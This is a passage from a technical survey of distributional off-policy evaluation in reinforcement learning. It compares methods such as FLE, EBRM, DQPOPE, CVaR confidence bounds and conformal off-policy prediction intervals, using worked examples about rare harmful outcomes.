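With 100 steps, perfect coverage and the logarithmic factor set to 1, guaranteeing an estimate of CVaR at 5% to within 5 points takes about 2.6 trillion logged steps. The result is valuable because it shows that the required data grow as a power of the horizon, but the sample size it gives is too large to be practical.

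### Tests of FLE

Wu and colleagues tested FLE on a simulated combination lock with 20 steps. At each step, one correct action keeps the agent on a good chain, and any other action moves it permanently to a bad one. The final reward is close to 1 on the good chain and close to −1 on the bad one. The target policy acts randomly one time in seven and otherwise chooses correctly. The table gives the approximate total variation error at three steps, averaged over five runs.

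| Step | Histogram, 100 points | Quantile, 100 levels | FLE, diffusion model | FLE, normal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.078 | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.494 | 0.234 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.603 | 0.292 | 0.039 |

The methods work backwards from the last step, so the estimate for step 1 depends on the most fits. For the quantile method and the diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images, the error roughly triples between the last step and step 1. The normal mixture does best, but it had an advantage because the true returns are a mixture of two normal distributions. Total variation is also a harsh measure for the quantile method, which represents a smooth distribution by separate points.

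A second test used 10 steps and two-component rewards, which lay on a ring for the good chain. None of the errors at the first step was small, but the diffusion model had the smallest at 0.357, compared with 0.438 for the normal mixture and 0.483 for a grid of 900 points.

The data in both tests were unusually favourable. Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 observations for each chain at each step, so the log had plenty of data from the good chain right up to the end. An agent acting at random, even with only two actions, would have reached the last step on the good chain once in about 524,000 episodes, which would have made $C$ enormous. So although FLE avoids exponentially growing weights, poor coverage can make $C$ grow exponentially instead.

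### Matching both sides of the equation at once

FLE holds the right-hand side of the Bellman equation fixed in each round and fits the left. Hong, Qi and Wong (2024), in *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization*, instead search for a single model whose two sides agree as closely as possible. Their method, the Energy Bellman Residual Minimizer or EBRM, measures disagreement by the energy distance

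$$\mathcal{E}(X, Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X - Y| - \mathbb{E}|X - X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y - Y'|$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are independent copies of $X$ and $Y$. For single-number returns, this equals twice the area under the squared gap between the CDFs.

Squaring the gap gives rare outcomes little influence. The next table compares the error of overlooking the fast action's accidents with the error of estimating a return of 6 for an action that always returns 7.

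| Distance | Accidents overlooked | Always one point too low |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, $p = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Energy | 0.02 | 2 |

A model with a small energy error can therefore still lack the accidents.

EBRM's advantage is that the class need not be complete. It only has to contain the true return distribution, a condition called realisability. Enlarging the class can only help satisfy realisability but, as Hong, Qi and Wong note, can break completeness. Under realisability and coverage, EBRM's average energy distance from the truth shrinks like $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ for $N$ logged steps. Energy distance is a squared measure, so the bound on the CDF gap shrinks only about as fast as $N^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes about 16 times the data.

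The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and continuous problems in which each action has a single possible result. Random transitions between continuous states are harder because the log usually contains only one next state for each exact state, so the method would compare the model with one random result instead of the full range.

If no model in the class is correct, the model that most nearly satisfies the Bellman equation may be far from the best approximation to the true distribution. A multi-step version applies the Bellman update $m$ times before comparing the two sides of the equation. The starting model's influence on the right-hand side shrinks like $\gamma^m$, so as $m$ grows, that side approaches the true distribution whichever model is used.

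Tests on three standard control problems (Acrobot, CartPole and Mountain Car) compared EBRM with a quantile method and MMDRL, an earlier kernel-based method. On CartPole, the average Wasserstein error over 100 simulations was 0.54 for EBRM, 5.15 for the quantile method and 5.54 for MMDRL. EBRM also had the lowest error on the other two problems.

A simulated problem with 30 states and a discount factor of 0.99 tested what happens when the model class is badly wrong. No model in the class could achieve an energy error below about 63.

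| Logged steps | EBRM, multi-step | FLE |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 124 | 449 |
| 5,000 | 82 | 626 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 781 |

FLE's error rose as data accumulated in a test that was deliberately unfavourable to it because it severely violated completeness. Even so, the result shows that a larger log may not make up for an unsuitable model class.

### Which distances are safe to minimise?

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation*, examine which measures of discrepancy can replace the likelihood in FLE's scheme of repeated fits. They call the general scheme fitted distributional evaluation and give three requirements. First, the Bellman update must contract in the distance used to judge the final answer. Second, averaged over the data, the discrepancy minimised in each round must be smallest at the exact update. Third, a small value of that discrepancy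 must imply a small distance from the exact update.

Wasserstein distance meets the first requirement but fails the second, which matters for safety. In the worked example, suppose the two outcomes come from two next states, a safe one that always returns 0 and a dangerous one that always returns −10. Each logged step then has a target of either 1 or −8, never the mixture. A model that always predicts 1 has an average Wasserstein distance of $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ from these targets, while the correct mixture has an average distance of 1.62. Minimising Wasserstein distance would therefore select the model that predicts no bad outcome, however large the log. With energy distance, the correct mixture has an average of 1.62 and the false prediction 1.8, so minimising it selects the correct mixture.

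Hong and colleagues prove that functional Bregman divergences, a large family of discrepancies, meet the second requirement. The family is closely related to strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster scores best on average by stating the true probabilities. It includes energy distance, the integrated squared difference between CDFs (the Cramér distance), and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which underlies maximum likelihood.

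The guarantees still assume coverage and completeness. When returns are bounded, minimising the Cramér distance gives a 1-Wasserstein error that shrinks with the amount of data $N$ as $N^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. Energy distance also handles returns with several components and no upper limit, but its guaranteed rate is much slower. For two components, the bound shrinks at best as $N^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes at least about 4,000 times as much data.

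Hong and colleagues tested the recipe on seven Atari games with up to 10,000 logged steps. Their versions had lower average errors than FLE and two quantile methods in most of the games. A version that minimised total variation performed badly. The ranking of the versions did not closely follow the theoretical rates, which the paper attributes to violated assumptions and the difficulty of training neural networks. The mismatch between the target and behaviour policies was mild in the main test. The target policy acted randomly 30% of the time and the behaviour policy 40%, and both otherwise followed the same trained policy, so no action was more than 1.17 times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy. The paper reports similar conclusions from further simulations with worse coverage.

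### Returns with several components

A treatment policy may have to balance benefit, side effects and cost. Two policies can have the same average for each of these but differ in how often a patient gets no benefit and also has severe side effects. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (Mohammadi, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates the joint distribution through its kernel mean embedding, the average-similarity function introduced for scans and symptom records. Like EBRM, the method looks for a model that makes the two sides of the Bellman equation match, but it uses a kernel distance instead of energy distance. It corrects for the difference between the logging policy and the policy being evaluated by weighting only the next action.

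The paper's main construction assumes that, for a given state and action, the part of the model that depends on the immediate reward is uncorrelated with the part that depends on the next state. Accidents are likely to break this assumption. Suppose that 1% of steps end in a crash that causes an immediate loss of 50 and leaves the vehicle in a state that leads to another loss of 50. The true chance of losing 100 is 1%. If the two losses were independent, that chance would be 0.01%, and the chance of losing 50 would be about 2%. The paper also describes an alternative that keeps each reward paired with its next state, which is safer for estimating risk.

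The theory gives a bound on the Wasserstein error in terms of the remaining mismatch between the two sides, raised to the power

$$\frac{r - 1}{d + 2r}$$

where $d$ is the number of components and $r$ is the order of the moment that the proof assumes to be bounded. With $d = 2$ and $r = 2$ the power is 1/6, so halving the bound requires a mismatch 64 times smaller. The mismatch also has to be small in the worst state, not just on average.

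Mohammadi and colleagues say their results do not bound the error of the estimate the algorithm actually computes. The fitted weights can be negative, so they are not probabilities, and obtaining tail probabilities requires a separate recovery step. The method can be used to compare joint outcomes, but it doesn't yet support guarantees about their tails.

### Learning every quantile

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills the gaps between fixed quantile levels by making the level an input to the model. Its method, DQPOPE, trains a neural network $f(s, a, \tau)$ to return the quantile at any level $\tau$. Entering a random level between 0 and 1 therefore gives a random draw from the learned return distribution. Each round follows the same pattern as FLE. For every logged step, DQPOPE draws a next action $a'$ from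 the target policy and a random level $u$, then computes $y = r + \gamma f(s', a', u)$. It then refits the network to these values, using the quantile loss at newly drawn random levels.

This removes the fixed levels but doesn't ensure that the network learns the extremes. If training draws levels uniformly, only 1% of them fall in the lowest 1% of the distribution.

On CartPole, Kuang and colleagues varied the share of logged actions that came from the target policy between 40% and 100%, and the rest were random. The Wasserstein error was smaller when the log was larger and when more of its actions came from the target policy.

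Two further tests estimated the mean return. In a one-step problem with 3,200 samples and very heavy-tailed rewards, averaging 32 quantiles gave a mean squared error of 0.0009, against 0.0113 for a network trained directly on the mean. With normally distributed rewards, the errors were 0.0006 and 0.0038. Kuang and colleagues attribute the lower errors to the quantile loss, which is less sensitive to outliers. However, the rewards were symmetric, so giving little weight to extremes caused no bias. With rare disasters and no equally large gains to balance them, it could make the estimated mean too high.

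The last test used hospital records of patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care. DQPOPE separated a policy trained by reinforcement learning from random, always-high and always-low dosing more clearly than the mean-based method. Because nobody knows the true value of these policies and the scores came from importance sampling on held-out patients, the test shows that the estimates were stable and plausible, but not that they were accurate.

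### Does the whole distribution cost no more data than the mean?

Kuang and colleagues claim that DQPOPE can estimate the full distribution with the same sample size that conventional methods need for the mean. The claim rests on their bound for the Wasserstein error with $p = 1$, which shrinks like

$$N^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}$$

apart from logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of inputs to the network and $\beta$ measures how smooth the updated quantile function is. Earlier work had proved the same rate for the mean. With $\beta = 2$ and $d = 4$, the rate is $N^{-1/4}$. Earlier papers had reached similar conclusions for problems with a small number of states, where the analyst could sample any state and action at will.

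The claim is plausible for the distribution as a whole. The error in the mean is never larger than the Wasserstein error, and in simple cases the two are equal. For example, an analyst who overlooks the fast action's accidents has an error of 1 by both measures.

The tail is a different matter. CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to $\alpha$, so

$$|\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha| \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\, W_1$$

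Guaranteeing the same precision for CVaR at 5% as for the mean requires a Wasserstein error 20 times smaller. If that error shrinks at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$, this takes $20^4 = 160{,}000$ times as much data, compared with 400 times as much at $N^{-1/2}$. So even when the whole distribution can be learned at the same rate as the mean, guaranteeing the same precision for its worst 5% takes more data.

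The theorem's assumptions also exclude the distributions that matter most here. It requires the quantile function to be smooth and the density of returns near each quantile to stay above some positive minimum. The fast action violates both conditions, because its quantile function jumps from −93 to 7 at a level of 0.01 and no returns lie in between. Kuang and colleagues also prove a slower bound, which shrinks like $N^{-1/8}$ in the same example, but it needs both conditions too.

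### What single-step methods need that reweighting does not

If the target policy is deterministic, reweighting discards any episode in which even one logged action differs from the one the policy would take. A single-step method can still learn from every step of that episode, and it can combine the start of one episode with the end of another.

Combining episodes in this way is valid only if the recorded state contains everything from the past that affects the future. Otherwise, the estimated tail can be badly wrong even if the mean is correct. Suppose 1% of vehicles have a fault that the recorded state doesn't show. These vehicles lose 1 point at each of 100 steps, for a return of −100, and the rest have a return of 0. A single-step method learns that a vehicle has a 1% chance of losing a point at each step and treats the losses as independent. Its estimated mean of −1 is correct, but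 its CVaR at 1% is about −4.4 instead of −100. Reweighting whole episodes would preserve the returns of −100.

Such faults can be hard to detect from single steps, since each step's reward has the right frequency, but they do show up in the logged whole-episode returns. If complete episodes are available, an analyst can use a single-step method to estimate the behaviour policy's own return distribution and compare it with the returns that actually occurred. A mismatch in the lower tail suggests a missing state variable or a poor model. A good match is less informative about states that only the target policy visits often. Some methods also deliberately make their tail estimates pessimistic where data are scarce.

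### How a small error grows in the tail

Even with complete states and good coverage, information about a late disaster has to pass back through every earlier fit. Suppose that a disaster 50 steps ahead has a probability of 1%, with the same returns as the fast action, and that each fit smooths away 5% of whatever disaster probability it receives. The first such fit turns 1% into 0.95%. To make that difference as large as one standard error, an analyst would need about 40,000 logged steps from similar states. After 50 fits, the estimate at the start is

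$$0.01 \times 0.95^{50} \approx 0.0008$$

The estimated mean is 6.9 instead of 6, and CVaR at 5% is about 5.5 instead of −13. If each fit raised the probability by 5% instead, the estimated probability would reach about 11%, and CVaR at 5% would be −93.

Discounting limits the accumulation but leaves room for large errors. If each fit has a Wasserstein error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the target policy's states and actions, and each update contracts by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$, the accumulated error there is at most

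$$\varepsilon\,(1 + \sqrt{\gamma} + \gamma + \cdots) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \sqrt{\gamma}}$$

This is about $19\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $200\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound for CVaR at 5% is 20 times larger, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a one-step error of 0.01 could become an error of 40 points in the tail.

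## How certain can the estimate be?

The error bounds for single-step methods contain quantities that an analyst cannot compute from the log, such as the coverage constant $C$. By reweighting whole episodes instead, the analyst can compute limits on the true CDF, and on any risk measure, that hold with a stated probability whatever the shape of the return distribution. This requires that the action probabilities are known and the returns lie in a known range.

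### A band around the whole CDF

For unweighted data, a classical result (the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality) puts a band of constant width around the estimated CDF. Chandak and colleagues explain why it does not carry over to weighted episodes. The steps of the weighted CDF have unequal heights, they need not add up to 1, and the episodes may come from several behaviour policies. They build a band in another way:

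1. Choose a few returns $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_K$, called key points. The CDF at $\kappa_i$ is the mean of $W\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \kappa_i\}$, so any confidence interval for the mean of a bounded quantity gives a lower limit $L_i$ and an upper limit $U_i$. If the interval at $\kappa_i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of the $\delta_i$.
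2. Extend the limits to all other returns. A CDF never decreases, so $L_i$ also holds at every higher return and $U_i$ at every lower one:

$$F_-(\nu) = \max_{\kappa_i \le \nu} L_i, \qquad F_+(\nu) = \min_{\kappa_i \ge \nu} U_i$$

3. Search the band for the CDFs that give the lowest and highest value of the risk measure.

More key points give the band finer steps but make each interval wider, because each gets a smaller share of the failure rate. The analyst should fix the key points in advance or choose them using a separate part of the data.

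Suppose the running example's log has 100,000 episodes and matches the expected counts, including 100 accidents, and we allow a 5% chance that at least one bound fails. With key points at −93, 5.9 and 6, an empirical Bernstein bound (a standard confidence limit that uses the sample variance) puts the CDF between 0.0027 and 0.0073 at the first two points and between 0.502 and 0.508 at 6.

The least favourable CDF in this band is its upper edge, which puts as much probability on low returns as the band allows. It has 0.73% of episodes at −93, about 50% just above 5.9 and the rest just above 6. Its mean, 5.2, and its CVaR at 5%, −8.5, are lower limits for the target policy. The lower edge is the most favourable CDF and gives upper limits of 6.2 for the mean and 0.6 for the CVaR. Bounding the variance takes a separate search, because the CDF with the largest variance follows the upper edge at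 low returns and the lower edge at high ones.

### Why the bounds hold simultaneously

If the band contains the true CDF, the true CDF was one of the candidates in every search, so every interval contains the true value of its risk measure. An interval can miss that value only when the band misses the true CDF, which happens at most 5% of the time. An analyst can therefore report the mean, the median, CVaR at ten levels and any other risk measure without widening the intervals. With twenty separate 95% intervals whose errors were independent, at least one would miss its true value about 64% of the time.

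This protection covers many measures, but only for one policy. An analyst who evaluates 50 policies and picks the one with the best lower limit tends to pick one with an estimate that is too favorable by chance. The bounds in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* hold for a whole class of policies at once, so they are suitable for choosing between policies. Their constants depend on the data and are typically smaller than the worst-case weight in earlier bounds.

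In simulated tests by Chandak and colleagues, the bounds on variance and CVaR shrank more slowly than those on the median. The running example shows why, since moving 0.2% of the probability from 6 to −93 leaves the median unchanged but lowers CVaR at 5% by about 4 points. Although the band is not specialised for any one statistic, its limits on the mean in the same tests were competitive with those of a method built for the mean alone, and it often needed only a tenth as much data to bound the variance as an earlier specialised method did.

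### A worst-case bound on the same log

For one-step problems, Huang and colleagues bound the largest error of the clipped importance-sampling CDF with a single number. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error at every threshold is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4\, W_{\max} \log(4/\delta)}{n} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\, \mathbb{E}_\beta[W^2] \log(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

This is a Bernstein bound, which uses both the mean squared weight and the largest weight. For the log of 100,000 episodes, with a largest weight of 5, a mean squared weight of 2.78 and $\delta = 0.05$, the two terms are 0.0009 and 0.0312, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.032. The alternative, a Hoeffding bound that uses only the largest weight, gives 0.094.

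A risk measure's Lipschitz constant limits how much an error in the CDF can change the measure. Returns in the example span 100 points, so the error bound is about 3.2 points for the mean and about 64 points for CVaR at 5%. The CVaR could only lie between −93 and 7, so a 64-point bound rules out very little.

Searching the band of width $\varepsilon$ directly, as in step 3 above, gives slightly tighter limits. The table compares them with the limits from the three key points.

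| | Estimate | Three key points | Uniform bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 | 5.9 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 5.2 to 6.2 | 2.8 to 6.5 |
| CVaR at 5% | −3.9 | −8.5 to 0.6 | −67 to 6 |

The uniform bound is so wide for CVaR because it has the same width at every threshold, so it must cover the noise where the CDF is hardest to estimate. In the far tail of this example, the estimate's standard deviation is only 0.0005, about a sixtieth of $\varepsilon$. The CVaR bound then takes the worst case, in which the whole error of 0.032 consists of accidents that the estimate missed. The true error is likely to be far smaller, but the theorem cannot guarantee that for every return distribution.

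A good estimator can also have a loose bound. The theorem of Huang and colleagues bounds the error of the doubly robust CDF at about 0.44 on the same log, although that estimator is often the less noisy one. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't account for how accurate the outcome model is, and they leave a tighter bound as an open problem.

### Bounds made for CVaR directly

An analyst who cares only about CVaR does not need to bound the whole curve. The general CVaR formula takes a maximum over $g$, so any fixed $g$ gives a value that is no higher than the true CVaR:

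$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \ge g - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[W \max(0,\, g - G)\big]$$

The right-hand side has one unknown, the mean weighted shortfall below $g$. With $g = 6$, fixed in advance, the weighted shortfall averages 0.495 in the log, and an empirical Bernstein bound puts the true mean below 0.672 with 95% confidence. CVaR at 5% is then at least $6 - 20 \times 0.672$, or about −7.4, compared with −67 from the uniform bound.

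The gain comes from the shortfall's variance, which is smaller when $\alpha$ is small because only a fraction of roughly $\alpha$ of the target policy's episodes fall below $g$. The main term of the direct bound therefore grows like $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ as $\alpha$ shrinks, while the uniform bound grows like $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 5\%$, these factors are about 4.5 and 20.

Researchers have also derived two-sided bounds of this kind. Thomas and Learned-Miller's 2019 bound is a sum of the sorted outcomes with adjusted weights. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) expresses its limits as sample CVaRs at shifted levels, which are easier to interpret. The paper works with costs. For returns, its upper limit drops the worst few percent of the sample, a share set by the error in the CDF, and averages the next fraction $\alpha$. The limits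 can also be used with a sample from a different distribution if the analyst can bound how far the two distributions differ.

### What the bootstrap gains and gives up

The bootstrap computes an interval by resampling the log instead of relying on a theorem. The analyst draws episodes from the log at random, with replacement, until the new log is as long as the old one, and recomputes the risk measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. Chandak and colleagues use a version that corrects for bias and skew, and their intervals were significantly tighter than those from the band. In the log with 100 accidents, an ordinary bootstrap interval for CVaR at 5% would run from about −5.9 to −2.0, less than half the width of the interval from the three key points.

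The bootstrap, however, does not guarantee coverage at any finite sample size, and the analyst has to compute a separate interval for each measure. The lack of guaranteed coverage matters most for rare harm. The log of 1,000 episodes used earlier has a 37% chance of containing no accidents. If it contains none, neither does any resample, so the interval for the probability of harm runs from zero to zero. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true value at most 63% of the time. The bootstrap is reasonable for the median of a long log, or for a tail that contains many events, but it is a poor basis for declaring a policy safe.

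### Prediction intervals for a single case

A doctor about to treat one patient needs to know the range of outcomes this patient might have under the new protocol. A bound on the policy's average or CVaR does not give that range. A prediction interval is a range that contains the outcome of one new case with a stated probability. Like the return distribution, it doesn't shrink to a point as data accumulate.

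Conformal prediction constructs such intervals around any model. Suppose first that the logged cases and the new case come from the same policy. The analyst fits a model on part of the data, sets aside 99 other cases for calibration, and scores each one by how badly the model predicted it, such as by the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes. The new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so with 90% probability it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. The interval consists of all outcomes whose distance from the model's prediction is no more than that calibration score. A poor model makes the interval wider but does not lower its coverage.

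Under a new policy, outcomes that were rare in the log may become common, and the ranking argument fails. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, repair it with weights. The weight of a case with context $x$ and outcome $y$ is

$$w(x, y) = \frac{\Pr_\pi(y \mid x)}{\Pr_\beta(y \mid x)}$$

Each calibration score counts in proportion to its weight. The new case also gets a share. Its score is unknown, so the method makes the most cautious choice and treats it as infinite. A candidate outcome belongs to the prediction set if its score is at or below the 90% quantile of this weighted distribution. The new case's weight depends on the candidate, so the analyst has to check a grid of possible outcomes one at a time.

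For example, suppose the calibration data is the log of 1,000 episodes and the model always predicts a return of 6. The scores are 0 for the 900 steady episodes, 1 for the 99 uneventful fast ones and 99 for the accident. Without weights, the 80% quantile of the scores is 0, so the prediction set contains only 6, which is the actual return for half of the target policy's trips. With weights, the three groups have total weights of 500, 495 and 5. The steady episodes then make up half of the total weight, so the quantile rises to 1 and the set contains 6 and 7.

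In practice, the analyst has to estimate the weights from a model of the outcomes and an estimate of the behaviour policy. Taufiq and colleagues prove that using estimated weights lowers the guaranteed coverage by at most half the average absolute error in the weights. They tested the method on a simulated problem with one context variable, four actions and 5,000 calibration cases. The table shows averages over ten runs for the case where the policies differed most, with a required coverage of 90%.

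| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 91% | 10.0 |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 90% | 9.6 |
| Conformal without weights | 85% | 9.0 |
| Sampling from the outcome model | 87% | 8.3 |
| Quantiles of the reweighted CDF | 94% | 43.1 |

The last row uses the CDF estimator of Huang and colleagues, which gives every case the same interval. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, argues that such intervals may be too conservative. This criticism is fair if the aim is to advise one patient, but if the aim is to judge a policy across a whole population, the wide interval correctly includes the differences between patients.

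A second test used website relevance scores from the Microsoft Ranking dataset. Weighted conformal sets covered between 89% and 91% of outcomes at every tested level of difference between the policies. Unweighted sets covered up to 96%, so ignoring the change of policy can make a prediction set too large as well as too small.

### Avoiding the outcome model

The weights of Taufiq and colleagues depend on the full probability distribution of outcomes, which is hard to model. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, avoid modelling it by selecting cases. For each logged case, they draw an action at random and keep the case if that action matches the logged one. Drawing the action from the target policy generally gives the wrong mix of cases. In the running example, it keeps half of the fast cases and half of the steady ones, so 90% of the kept cases are still steady.

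The method instead draws actions from an auxiliary policy whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi(a \mid x)/\beta(a \mid x)$, and keeps the logged cases whose action matches the draw. In this example, the auxiliary policy picks the fast action 90% of the time and the steady action 10% of the time. The method therefore keeps 90% of the fast cases, which were a tenth of the log, and 10% of the steady cases, which were nine tenths, so the two actions end up equally common, as under the target policy. Some contexts produce more matches than others, and a weight that depends only on the context corrects for this. If the behaviour policy is known, the coverage guarantee is exact for any sample size, however wrong the outcome model is.

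Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment on a short-video platform with two million daily users, where some users saw a pop-up window suggesting the search function. Four versions of the method had coverage between 89.6% and 91.0%, against a target of 90%. Nobody had run the new pop-up policy, so these figures are estimates from held-out records of the experiment.

### Average coverage and coverage from the log in hand

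A conformal guarantee of 90% coverage is an average over contexts, so it can hide failures in some of them. If a tenth of trips are on ice, intervals that cover 50% of icy trips and 94.4% of the others have an average coverage of 90%. No method can guarantee the same coverage in every context without further assumptions. As a partial remedy, Taufiq and colleagues suggest calibrating separately within each group that matters.

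The guarantee also holds only on average over the logs that the analyst might have collected. With 100 calibration cases from the target policy, standard conformal prediction sets the cut-off for a 90% interval so that nine cases fall outside. About 45% of such calibration sets give an interval that covers less than 90% of future cases, and an analyst cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

Wan, Li and Wu (2025), in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, address this second problem. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and here it means a guarantee such as

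$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{log}}\Big[\Pr\big(Y \in I(X) \mid \text{log}\big) \ge 0.9\Big] \ge 0.95$$

where $I(X)$ is the interval for context $X$. At least 95% of logs must give intervals that cover at least 90% of future cases.

Their method first keeps each logged case with a probability equal to its importance weight divided by the largest possible weight, so the kept cases follow the target policy's distribution exactly. In the running example, it keeps every fast case and one steady case in nine. The method then uses the binomial distribution to set a stricter limit on how many calibration cases may fall outside the interval. If an interval covered only 90% of future cases, the chance that at most four of 100 calibration cases fell outside it would be 2.4%, and the chance that at most five did would be 5.8%. The method keeps this chance below 5%, so it allows four instead of nine. With fewer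 than 29 calibration cases it gives an infinite interval, because even if none of them fell outside a finite interval, the evidence would be too weak.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods in 1,000 simulations with 2,000 cases each and a required coverage of 80%. They deliberately gave the method of Taufiq and colleagues a misspecified outcome model, and its coverage generally fell below 80%. The PAC method reached 80% in most runs, and its intervals widened only moderately as the permitted share of bad logs fell from 50% to 1%.

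The method discards data, keeping on average one case in $W_{\max}$, which is a fifth of the log in the running example. If nobody recorded the action probabilities, error in the estimated weights also reduces the guaranteed coverage.

### Extensions to many-step decisions

Selecting cases becomes impractical over long episodes, because every action has to match. Zhang and colleagues' auxiliary policy keeps 18% of the cases in the running example. After ten such decisions, it would keep about one episode in 28 million. They tested their method on episodes of up to five steps and describe the loss as unavoidable without further assumptions. Wan and colleagues leave the many-step case to future work.

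For returns that never stop accumulating, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, calibrate on short pieces of episodes. From each logged state they add up the next $k$ observed rewards and complete the sum with a random draw from a learned return distribution:

$$\tilde G = \sum_{h=0}^{k-1} \gamma^h R_{t+h} + \gamma^k\, \tilde G(S_{t+k})$$

The score is the distance between the pseudo-return and the predicted mean return. The method then samples calibration pieces at random, with weights that correct for the difference between the policies. In tests on synthetic problems and Mountain Car, its intervals had better coverage than intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles.

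The guarantee is weaker than in the one-step case. It holds only as the data grow without limit, and errors in the learned distribution and the estimated weights weaken it further. With $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the learned part of the pseudo-return is still multiplied by $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. If the model has smoothed away a disaster 50 steps ahead, it will also be missing from the calibration scores, and the interval will look well calibrated even though it leaves the disaster out.

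*PERRY* (2025) uses an approximation and auxiliary data to extend conformal intervals to problems with large or continuous state spaces. In all of the paper's test problems with continuous states, these intervals were narrower than those of an earlier many-step method. The paper also gives confidence intervals for the policy's average value, and these contained the true value in every test problem.

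### How bad are the outcomes outside the interval?

A prediction interval limits how often outcomes fall outside it, but it does not measure how bad those outcomes are. In the running example, the weighted prediction set consists of the returns 6 and 7 at both the 80% and 99% levels. It can leave out the accident at −93 because accidents happen in only 0.5% of the target policy's trips. If an accident subtracted 10,000 points from the return instead of 100, the set would not change, but the target policy's CVaR at 5% would fall from −3.9 to −994.

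Raising the level does not solve this. At 99.9%, the share of weight that the method places at infinity exceeds the permitted miss rate, so the set includes every candidate that would have a weight of 5, even if nothing like it happened in the log.

A two-sided interval can also have all its misses on the harmful side. An analyst can instead score only how far the outcome falls below the prediction, which gives a lower limit that at most 10% of cases fall below. That limit works like a VaR for a single case, and it also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are.

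## How are estimators compared, and how does the choice of dataset change the result?

An analyst with a real log cannot check an estimate without running the target policy. Researchers therefore compare estimators mainly on simulated problems, where they can run the policy easily and without harming anyone. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers had tested their methods under such different conditions that practitioners could not tell which estimator to trust. They compared a broad range of estimators and released their software as a shared benchmark, but both the comparison and the benchmark cover only estimates of the mean.

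### A fair comparison, step by step

1. Choose a task with a simulator, and fix the horizon, the discount factor and the reward, including the cost of harm.
2. Fix the target policies. At least one should combine a good average with a bad tail, or the test cannot show whether an estimator notices the difference.
3. Run each target policy afresh many times. The distribution of these returns serves as the truth.
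4. Generate logs under several behaviour policies, with many independent logs for each.
5. Run every estimator on the same logs with the same information, such as the logged action probabilities. Tune settings on the log alone, since a real log comes with no truth to tune against.
6. Score each estimate against the truth, and report how the errors vary from log to log as well as their average.

The third step can be expensive. If $n$ fresh runs estimate a harm probability $p$, the standard error as a fraction of $p$ is

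$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

In the running example, the target policy has an accident in 0.5% of trips. Estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes $0.995/(0.005 \times 0.1^2) = 19{,}900$ runs, which contain about 100 accidents. Even then, the "true" CVaR at 5% has a standard error of about one point. Estimating the probability of a harm one-tenth as likely with the same relative precision takes about ten times as many runs.

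Kuang and colleagues used the outcomes of 1,000 runs as the true distribution for CartPole. That may be enough to show the general shape of a distribution, but in the running example 1,000 runs would contain about five accidents, so the measured accident rate would have a relative standard error of 45%. Even a perfect estimate would appear to have a Wasserstein error of about 0.19 on average. Adding more logs would not remove this error, because every estimate is compared with the same inaccurate reference distribution. In a small task, such as a grid with known transition probabilities, the evaluator can avoid this problem by calculating the true distribution exactly.

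In the fifth step, the settings can change which method is more accurate. In the one-step test by Kuang and colleagues with normally distributed rewards, the quantile method was more accurate than the network trained on the mean when it averaged 32 quantiles, but less accurate when it averaged only four, with a mean squared error of 0.0047 against the network's 0.0038.

The sixth step needs independent logs because resampling one log does not measure the same thing. On the hospital records, Kuang and colleagues repeated the final scoring 500 times, each time on a resample of the same held-out patients. The spread of those scores shows how much they depend on which patients are in the test set, but not how much the estimate would change if the hospital had collected another log.

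### Varying one condition at a time

A test should vary the gap between the logging and target policies, the size of the log, the horizon, the randomness of the environment, the amount of hidden state and the number of harmful outcomes in the log. These conditions tend to change together, so in a carelessly designed test, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another.

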